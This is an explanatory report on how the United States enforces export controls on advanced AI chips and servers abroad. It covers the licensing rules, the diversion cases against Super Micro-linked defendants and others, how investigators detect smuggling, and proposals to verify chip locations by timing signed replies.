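# Enforcing Export Controls on Advanced Computing Hardware Across Borders

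## What the controls cover and why they must be enforced abroad

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods may leave a country, where they may go and who may use them. Since October 2022, the United States has applied these controls to the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to the servers that contain them, mainly to keep both out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) deal mostly with dual-use goods, which are commercial products that also have military uses.

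Diversion means sending controlled goods to a destination or user other than the one the seller declared or BIS licensed. Typically, a company in a third country orders servers, states in writing that it will use them there, and then passes them on. The third country is then a transit country, meaning one that the goods pass through or where someone falsely declares they will stay.

Sales records and chip locations can also differ for legitimate reasons. Nvidia, the US company that designs most of these chips, attributed 22 percent of its global revenue from chip sales to Singapore, but buyers used only 1 percent of the chips there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that most of the advanced chips in those sales records go straight to their final destinations without entering the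 country. The gap is therefore not evidence of diversion, but investigators can learn little from sales records about where a chip is.

### What a licence requirement is

A licence requirement is a prohibition that the government can lift for a particular transaction. Before shipping, an exporter must establish what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The EAR sort goods into numbered entries. Advanced chips fall mainly under entry 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090. If the item, destination, recipient or use triggers a licence requirement and no standing exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS and wait for a decision.

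BIS decides under a published review policy that differs by destination. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that since November 2026 BIS has presumed approval for some destinations, such as the United Arab Emirates, and denial for most transactions involving China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The EAR list the embargoed countries, which also include Russia, Iran and North Korea, as Country Group D:5. BIS instead reviews certain lower-performance chips for China case by case.

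BIS approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Finding an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre therefore does not prove that it was smuggled. An investigator also needs to know which model it is, who bought it and whether a licence covered the sale.

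### How US law follows the goods

The EAR attach to the item itself, and BIS claims jurisdiction over a US-origin item wherever it is, whereas an ordinary customs check ends at the border.

A reexport is the sending of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and it can need a US licence, like the original export. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside a single foreign country. A Malaysian distributor that sells servers only to other Malaysian companies can therefore need a US licence. In November 2026, BIS broadened what it treats as a transfer. It now counts a data centre's change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs authorisation, as WilmerHale noted in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The operator must obtain that authorisation even if it had no part in importing the hardware.

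These controls apply only to items under US jurisdiction, but factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. BIS covers them through the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chips generally meet that test because their designers use American design software and the factories use American machines.

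A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so after somebody builds it into a foreign-made board or server, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A server builder who uses such chips therefore cannot rely on the older de minimis rule, which normally exempts a foreign-made product from the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, the limit for most destinations.

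If a Taiwanese firm assembles a server around Nvidia chips made in Taiwan and sells it to a trading company in Malaysia, US law governs the sale, any resale within Malaysia and any shipment onward to China. This is true even though the server has never been in the United States and neither the seller nor the buyer is American. Whether each transfer needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the parties.

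### Total processing performance

BIS needs a number that separates the chips it controls from the ones in ordinary computers. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. These operations are most of what a chip does when it trains an AI model. The factor of 2 is included because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

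Nvidia rates the H100, in its version for large servers, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That rating already counts multiplications and additions separately, so MacTOPS is half of it, about 494.5, and

TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but the numbers are half as long, so its score is the same. That score is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800. A common server with eight H100s totals about 127,000.

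The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the technology news site TechCrunch equated 12 million TPP, a threshold elsewhere in the November 2026 rule, with about 750 H100 or H200 chips. As a rough check, that works out to about 16,000 TPP per chip. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 despite its larger, faster memory, because TPP does not measure memory.

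Buyers could also get around a limit based on TPP alone by combining many small chips. Since 2023 BIS has therefore also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 crosses the main threshold if its density is at least 5.92. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

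The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision stopped using the speed of a chip's connections to other chips as a test and added performance density, which caught products designed to fall just below the old limits. It also extended the licence requirement to some forty countries, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country, wherever that company operated. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more foreign direct product rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May the Trump administration announced that it would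 not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure what still applied, as Morrison Foerster recounted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened policy towards China, moving certain chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. By May 2026 BIS had issued guidance that the headquarters test still applied to Chinese-owned buyers outside China, as Quartz (2026) reported.

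The 2023 revision's list of covered countries, given in full in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), did not include Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Companies there could buy advanced chips without a licence if they had no parent company in an embargoed country and no other restriction applied. This remained true in practice for three years.

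### The five-country rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect at once while the agency still collected comments. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has limited how much computing power foreign data centres may supply to Chinese companies. It also requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, and servers containing them, to or within the five countries, whatever their intended use. BIS justified the licence requirement by citing an unacceptable risk of diversion, and it can add countries. Goods already on their way when BIS published the rule had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

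BIS reviews applications case by case. It weighs the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the destination country's export controls work, and how far that country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian data centre's chance of getting chips thus depends partly on what Malaysian customs officers do.

Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the sales every month. Each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can then compare the reports with what inspectors later find. But the reports are only as accurate as the supplier's knowledge of its customer, and a report made at delivery cannot show that the chips are still there six months later.

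The larger change is to when an offence begins. Before the rule, a seller could ship H100 servers to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia without a licence unless it knew, or had reason to know, of a forbidden use or an onward sale. The clear breach came when somebody sent the servers on to China, and US officers had no power in Malaysia to stop that shipment. To pursue the original seller, investigators had to show what it had known months earlier about the customer's plans.

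The first leg now needs its own licence, unless the American exemption applies. An unlicensed shipment to Malaysia breaks US law as soon as it leaves, so BIS does not have to wait for the goods to reach China or prove that anyone meant to send them there. American customs officers can hold servers at a US port. They never see servers shipped from Taiwan, but the supplier often has a lot of American business to lose. The licence application also gives BIS the name of the user and a chance to ask questions before delivery. A buyer can still obtain a licence with a false story and then send the servers on, and that second journey still takes place abroad.

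BIS also told the governments of transit countries that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and would consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US control system for them. Foreign companies and individuals involved could face temporary export prohibitions or a place on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign parties. BIS puts pressure on governments, although the offenders are private traders, because American authority abroad is limited.

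### Where US authority stops

International law distinguishes a state's power to make rules about conduct abroad from its power to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it, usually because the other state has consented.

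A BIS agent who learns that a warehouse in Malaysia holds diverted servers cannot enter by force, seize the servers or arrest the owner. Malaysian officers can if Malaysian law gives them grounds, but the lack of an American licence is not by itself an offence under another country's law. The United States can ask them to act, give them evidence, threaten consequences, or wait until the goods or the people enter a place where its own officers have powers.

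Singapore is friendly to the United States, but Wong said on 17 November 2026, in response to the new rule, that it does not enforce other countries' export controls. He said it would act against businesses that use the country to get round those controls or that break Singapore law, and he offered to facilitate US checks on companies there, as Head Topics reported. The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports a joint statement by two Singapore ministries that they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade foreign export controls. American officials can therefore inspect a Singapore data centre with Singapore's permission, but a prosecution there requires a breach of Singapore law, such as a false declaration.

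During the Cold War, the United States and its allies handled this problem partly together. From 1949 to 1994 they ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which had 17 member countries by the end and agreed by unanimous consent on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had a tiny staff and could not punish violators, and a good deal of equipment still reached the Soviet Union, some of it through member countries. But a West German customs officer who stopped a listed computer was enforcing West Germany's own controls. Today's chip controls are partly unilateral. Some allies restrict related goods under their own laws, but the United States chose the TPP thresholds and the five new countries itself, and it relies on foreign officers to stop goods that their governments may never have agreed to control.

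Under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully violates the controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent. The civil maximum per violation is $300,000, which inflation adjustments had raised to $374,474 by 2025, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI servers, the maximum is set by the transaction value, so a $100 million sale could bring a penalty of up to $200 million. BIS can also bar an offender from trading in US-controlled goods.

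A US server maker has to take these penalties seriously because its staff, property and bank accounts are within reach of American courts. A broker who lives and keeps his money in a transit country can ignore the fine, and he will not serve an American prison sentence unless he enters the United States or another government extradites him.

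## Finding out that servers are being diverted

BIS cannot request a seizure or build a case until someone notices that servers are not where the buyer promised to use them. American customs officers do not see a truck leave a warehouse in Bangkok, and the people who sent it have reason to hide it. Investigators rely on sellers, inspectors, customs and bank records, informants, private messages and hidden trackers. These sources differ most in how early they reveal a diversion. A seller's doubts about an order can keep the servers from leaving, while a message found two years later can only help convict someone.

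### What the seller can learn

A seller can question a buyer before anyone else does, asking who owns the company, what business it is in, where the servers will run and who will use them. If the answers are poor, the seller can refuse the order without having to prove anything.

Nvidia knows less about who holds its chips after each resale. It sells them to server builders, who sell complete machines to data centres and cloud companies, which may pass them on. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* summarised his testimony as saying that Nvidia requires its direct customers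 to obey the export controls but can see very little of what happens after that.

Some sellers also visit customers after delivery. Huang described a visit to a data-centre site in Malaysia connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Nvidia suspended shipments to Megaspeed after learning that it could not open certain boxes at one site, and Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating. A seller has no power to search a customer's building. If the customer refuses access, the seller can stop selling, but it still does not know where the earlier shipments went.

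Huang had previously said that Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion", as CBS News recalled in *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. When House members asked him at a closed session on 1 December whether he stood by such statements, he would not answer and pointed instead to Nvidia's compliance procedures, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Two days later he told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

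The two statements may conflict less than they appear to. A clean sample is good evidence about the sites Nvidia visited but weak evidence about the others, particularly if customers know which sites it will visit. Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), claims more narrowly that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China. The strength of that assurance depends on how thoroughly Nvidia checked for diversion. Representative Brian Mast, who heard the general counsel's closed testimony on 2 December, thought that Nvidia probably had controls suited to "a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

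Nvidia has since said it will continue its visits and require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can verify where their chips are, according to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*.

Sellers' shipping records can also identify the buyer of a server found in China. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said on 30 November 2026 that servers reportedly found in Shanghai were units it had shipped to a Malaysian customer late in 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Investigators can now question that customer, but about a year after the sale.

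### Inspections by BIS

An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the recipient listed in the paperwork. BIS makes some checks before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is real and could use the goods. It makes others, called post-shipment verifications, after delivery.

BIS posts export control officers to a few American embassies and consulates. In the mid-2020s it had about a dozen worldwide, with one officer in Singapore covering Southeast Asia and Australasia. With help from visiting agents and other embassy staff, they completed somewhat more than a thousand checks a year. Those checks covered everything under the EAR, including aircraft parts and laboratory equipment, so only some of them were of AI servers.

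Before the five-country rule, BIS usually received no licence application that would prompt it to check buyers in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so it depended on visits after delivery. Arranging a visit with the host government and the buyer usually gives the buyer some warning. If the buyer refuses, BIS can treat it as a risk from then on, so a buyer who wants more servers is likely to allow the visit and have equipment in place for inspectors to see.

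### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors describe this in their case against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California server maker. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker they call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to the buyer through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The indictment calls the buyer "Company-1". Engadget's *NVIDIA's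 smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators diverted at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The Justice Department's announcement does not include a separate total for the servers that reached China.

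Super Micro's own compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space. The seller's checks had worked up to that point, but a senior executive and a manager with sales to protect were in a position to undo them.

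In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at dummies, non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers, and that the real machines had already gone to China. The Justice Department says the defendants staged thousands of dummies during the scheme.

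On 18 December, the day before a BIS inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others preparing some of the same dummies in a rented warehouse. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then put on the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors allege that at the inspection, Sun answered the Commerce officer's questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

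Sun pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiring to violate the export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, dates the plea to 8 October 2026. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, a month after Reuters had reported the plea. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors request it, and the court will sentence him in September 2027.

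Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, as Constantin reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The allegations against both men remain unproven. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first drew investigators to the case.

### Why a count is weak evidence

An inspector who counts servers confirms only that a certain number of objects have the right size and labels, which could be true even if none of them works. Serial numbers are supposed to tie each machine to a sale, but the stickers that carry them can be moved to other machines. Even if every server is genuine, the inspector can't tell from a count whether they will still be there the following week.

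Testing a few machines properly is worth more than counting all of them. The inspector picks servers at random, starts them up and reads the serial numbers that the chips store electronically. If a fraction *f* of a large stock is fake and the inspector tests *n* machines, the chance of meeting only genuine ones is roughly

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If half the stock is fake, ten tests miss the fraud about once in a thousand inspections. If only a tenth is fake, ten tests miss it 35 percent of the time, and the inspector needs 29 tests to bring that below 5 percent. In the Super Micro case, where every server the auditors saw was allegedly a dummy, one test would probably have been enough.

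This can be hard to do in practice. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary wall socket supplies, and a storage warehouse may have no suitable power supply. The inspector may have to open the case and examine the boards, or take a few machines somewhere else. The formula also assumes that the inspector chooses which machines to check. If the buyer chooses them, or moves genuine ones from one warehouse to another between visits, the result is much less reliable.

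### Comparing purchases with electricity

A seller can do another check before shipping anything, using only the order and some public information. AI servers need a great deal of power, and a buyer who really means to run them must have somewhere to plug them in. The calculation is

power needed = number of servers × power per server × overhead for cooling.

The published accounts give Company-1's spending, $2.5 billion, but not the total number of servers, which has to be estimated using a price from another case. The indictment in the case of Greg Lui, a California computer seller, cites an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers.

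Nvidia rates its own eight-H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. The chips account for 5.6 kilowatts of that, at 700 watts each, and processors, fans and networking for most of the rest. Cooling and electrical losses might add another 30 percent in an efficient building. That gives

8,900 × 10.2 kW × 1.3 ≈ 118 megawatts.

Some of the servers held newer B200 chips, which cost more and use more power. If all of them were B200 servers at an assumed $450,000 and 14.3 kilowatts each, the same money would buy about 5,600 machines needing about 103 megawatts. The power estimate changes little because the higher price means fewer servers, which offsets the higher power draw of each one. Servers rarely run at their maximum rated power all day, but a data centre has to be able to supply it.

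Both results are close to the roughly 100 megawatts that Engadget cites from Bloomberg's reporting. In that reporting, officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the data-centre space its purchases required. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a little-known company was buying enough hardware to fill a large part of that capacity. A data centre of that size would have been hard to overlook.

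Nvidia rejected the argument. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity for America, "not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that servers are assets that help a start-up raise money and secure data-centre space.

A shortfall in a buyer's data centre capacity does not prove diversion, because buyers can order chips before their buildings are ready. A rule against ordering early would favour companies that are already large. But a company with a real growth plan can point to a building site, a lease and a date for its grid connection. The landlord and the power company can confirm these independently, which matters because prosecutors allege that Company-1's leases were false. If the servers are in storage, an inspector can test them there. A shortfall therefore seems a good enough reason to hold a shipment until the buyer has explained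 it.

The check is much less useful for small orders. Lui's 27 servers would have needed about 360 kilowatts with cooling, which many existing data centres could supply. A company that owns a large, genuine data centre could also divert a few hundred servers without creating a visible gap.

### Customs and bank records

Exporters must file an electronic declaration with US customs for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for licensed goods of any value. The declaration names the exporter and the destination, describes the goods and has a field for their export control classification. Customs receives it before the goods leave, so it is one of the earliest sources of information about diversion. But it relies on what the exporter or its agent reports, and the American data doesn't include servers shipped from Taiwan.

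A declaration can also be accurate without revealing a diversion, as the charges against Lui illustrate. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, a packing list showed 27 H100 servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. A shipment to Malaysia needed no licence at the time. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others gave the manufacturers false papers about the final users and sent the servers on to China through freight companies.

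The payments looked more suspicious than the shipping papers. Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysia-based shipping companies, and a freight company does not normally pay for the servers it carries. A bank can notice such payments while the trade is still going on, and US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. But banks see a huge number of ordinary payments for electronics, and smugglers can route payments through a plausible trading company. Investigators often turn to bank records only after they have identified a suspect.

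The indictment also cites an email in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official that all 27 servers had gone to China. The Los Angeles Times does not explain why he wrote it or how the American investigation began. Lui was arrested nearly two years after the last alleged sale. He is charged with conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

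In the Tampa case, the buyer's name could have alerted a supplier before the first sale, because an estate agency is an odd customer for AI chips. Prosecutors say that a Florida company called Janford Realtor bought Nvidia chips for China although it had never completed a property deal. According to Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026), the company received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, and 400 A100 chips were shipped through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. Dennis does not say how agents learned of the scheme.

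### People inside the supply chain

The Houston investigation has the best public record of how a tip became a seizure. In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), BIS special agent Tyler Fox describes the investigation in a sworn statement supporting a charge against Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company with a Chinese parent. Fox's account remains an allegation against Yuan.

On 10 May 2025, agents interviewed a representative of an American logistics company that handled freight for a Chinese firm. He told them that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse and another 26 were on the way. He had photographs of Nvidia products from an earlier shipment, and he knew that two "engineers" would inspect the new goods two days later. Fox does not say how the agents came to speak to him.

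An undercover agent went to the warehouse on 12 May and watched the two men cover Nvidia labels with stickers for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One of them said in Mandarin that it was for "export purposes". The next day BIS detained the goods, which it later valued at about $30.3 million.

Agents also searched the customs declarations that month. Since March, a New York shipping company had been declaring "adapter" goods, with no licence or classification number, for delivery to an air freight facility near Toronto. Agents traced the American company named in the declarations to a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. The entries had been in the government's database for two months, but a blank field and an ordinary description do not stand out among all the other exports. They became useful as evidence once the logistics company's representative had told agents where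 to look.

The people expecting the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered him $1 million for their return. They insisted on an inspection first. Yuan allegedly arranged the inspectors, who opened every box on 27 May and checked the contents against a list that included 91 H200 baseboards, each holding eight chips. The inspection confirmed for BIS what the disguised goods were.

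By then, an employee of Yuan's company was helping agents. He told them about 85 more Nvidia chips in the company's Virginia office, photographed the boxes and later sent the shipping document. Agents followed the pallet to New Jersey, where the destination on its papers was changed from Germany to Taiwan. BIS detained it two days before it was due to fly.

An insider can tell agents what is in a box before it leaves the country, which agents can't learn from a customs form or a bank transfer. But agents have to find someone who knows enough and is willing to talk, and defence lawyers will ask about that person's motives. Fox recorded that the employee had no criminal history and did not want money or leniency, but was seeking permanent residency in the United States.

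Rewards are one way to find more such people. In large money-laundering and sanctions cases, the US Treasury can pay the person who reported the violation 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, proposed a similar programme at BIS for export violations. At the maximum civil penalty, a tip about a $100 million sale might earn $20 million or more. Because the government can pay a share only of what it collects, rewards would probably work better against sellers with American assets than against brokers who keep their money abroad.

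### Messages and hidden trackers

To prove that a violation was wilful, prosecutors need to show what people knew. Messages are the best evidence of this, which a packing list cannot provide. Fortune (2026) quotes texts from the Super Micro indictment in which an executive sent Liaw an article about accused chip smugglers and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly reassured him and went on asking about orders.

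One message suggests that sellers could also look for buyers rushing to beat a new rule. Liaw allegedly urged a customer to "run fast before May 13", and the $510 million of diverted servers moved between late April and mid-May 2025. Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May. A sudden rush from a buyer with no visible data centre deserves a closer look, although honest buyers also hurry before a rule takes effect.

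Investigators usually obtain messages late, from a seized phone or a cooperating witness, and people delete them. After BIS detained the New Jersey goods, a member of one chat told the others to dissolve it and "Delete everyone", but Fox could still quote the chat at length.

A tracker hidden in a shipment can reveal diversion earlier, while the goods are still moving, and it still works if someone moves a serial-number sticker. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to go to China. But agents must already suspect a shipment and reach it before it leaves, so they can use a tracker to check a tip but still need the tip. If someone repacks the servers, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case, the tracker may stay behind with the packaging. And even if the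 signal shows a shipment moving from Kuala Lumpur towards China, American agents need a foreign customs officer to stop it.

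## Making chips report where they are

Location verification is a technical test of where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. The test could cover every chip connected to the internet, whereas agents can hide trackers only in shipments they already suspect.

### How the check works

The server first has to identify the chip that is replying. Each advanced Nvidia chip contains a secret cryptographic key, which it can use to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed the message without learning the secret key. Engineers call this attestation.

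In 2024 Brass and Aarne set out the design that later proposals build on, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank). It relies on landmarks, which are trusted servers in known places. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
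3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
4. The landmark repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time, since congestion on the network can only make a reply slower.

A later unsigned proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 repetitions. It notes that most AI chips cannot run the exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to relay the messages. That processor must not be able to copy the key, or another machine could reply in the chip's place.

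GPS would be far more precise, but the device calculates its own position, and the regulator has to trust the position it reports. According to IAPS, equipment costing about $200 can fake GPS signals, and the real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

### What the distance bound can tell apart

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the message has to travel both ways:

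maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur replies to a landmark in Singapore with a round trip of 10 ms. That places the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. The two cities are only about 310 km apart, but cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the bound is much larger than the true distance. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island province of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so even this loose bound shows that the chip cannot be in China.

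The table applies the same calculation to other cities, using approximate straight-line distances and leaving out China's small outposts in the South China Sea.

| Landmark in | Nearest part of China | Distance | Round trip that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta | Hainan | 2,700 km | under 27 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan | 1,970 km | under 19 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | Hainan | 1,870 km | under 18 ms |
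| Bangkok | southern Yunnan | 830 km | under 8 ms |
| Taipei | Fujian | 170 km | under 1.5 ms |
| Hanoi | Guangxi | 140 km | under 1.4 ms |

The check suits Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia well but is harder to apply in Thailand. A 10 ms reply to Bangkok rules out Shenzhen, about 1,700 km away, and Kunming, about 1,270 km away, but not the southern edge of Yunnan. A data centre in Chiang Rai, in the far north of Thailand, is nearly 700 km from Bangkok and only about 200 km from China. Its replies to Bangkok might take 12 ms, too long to show that a chip is outside China, so it would need a landmark nearby. Hanoi and Taipei need landmarks in or very near the city.

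The bound also cannot separate Singapore from Johor Bahru, just across the Malaysian border. They are about 25 km apart, which adds only a quarter of a millisecond to the round-trip time, less than ordinary network delays. A chip could cross the border without failing the check, even though the move may need a reexport licence.

The figure of 200 km per millisecond assumes ordinary fibre. A regulator who wanted a bound that holds for any network would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, and take a 10 ms reply to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km. That still rules out China if the reply is to a server in Singapore, but a reply to a server in Bangkok would have to arrive within about 5.5 ms to do the same.

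A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply can be caused by congestion, so a chip in Malaysia can look as distant as one in Shanghai. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, and so can calibration, in which landmarks time messages to each other over known distances. The unsigned proposal cites research with median errors under 100 km, including a European test with 80 landmarks. But in about 5 percent of the measurements behind its calibration curve, the true distance was greater than the curve allowed, so the proposal calls for measurements over hours or days before a result is treated as suspicious.

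### A register of chips

A chip's reported location is of little use to an investigator who doesn't know where the chip should be. A reply from Malaysia is normal if a Malaysian company bought the chip for its own data centre, but suspicious if a Brazilian company did. A landmark also can't detect that a chip is missing if the chip has never contacted it.

A register would fill both gaps by listing each chip's serial number, owner and location. BIS already receives quantities and buyers' names in licence applications and export declarations. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that those records show what an exporter shipped over time, not what is in a building now. To stay accurate, the register would need a report of every resale, including those between foreign companies, and some foreign governments may not help collect these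 reports.

The entry should also include the public half of the chip's key. Anyone who can read a printed serial number can print a copy of the label or move it to a different machine, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. A dummy with a perfect label cannot sign a fresh random number, because the secret key stays inside the real chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers for a quick screening, then confirm the result with a signed reply from the running chip.

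With a register, BIS could also check chips that are switched off. Avellar and Grunewald propose that it pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. By the sampling formula for inspections, a buyer who had diverted a tenth of a large stock would have less than a 5 percent chance of meeting 29 such requests. The disruption would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one fleet of 1,056. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica, and the host government would have to tolerate the arrangement.

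### Nvidia's software

Researchers have shown that the basic method works on H100 chips, though only in a rudimentary prototype. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a higher estimate of under $1 million for the chip software plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The top of that range is about the price of 45 H100 servers in the Lui case.

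In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software, now named Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service that customers install themselves. It reports the temperature, power use and faults of customers' chips. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, Reuters found that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in by timing its communication with Nvidia's servers.

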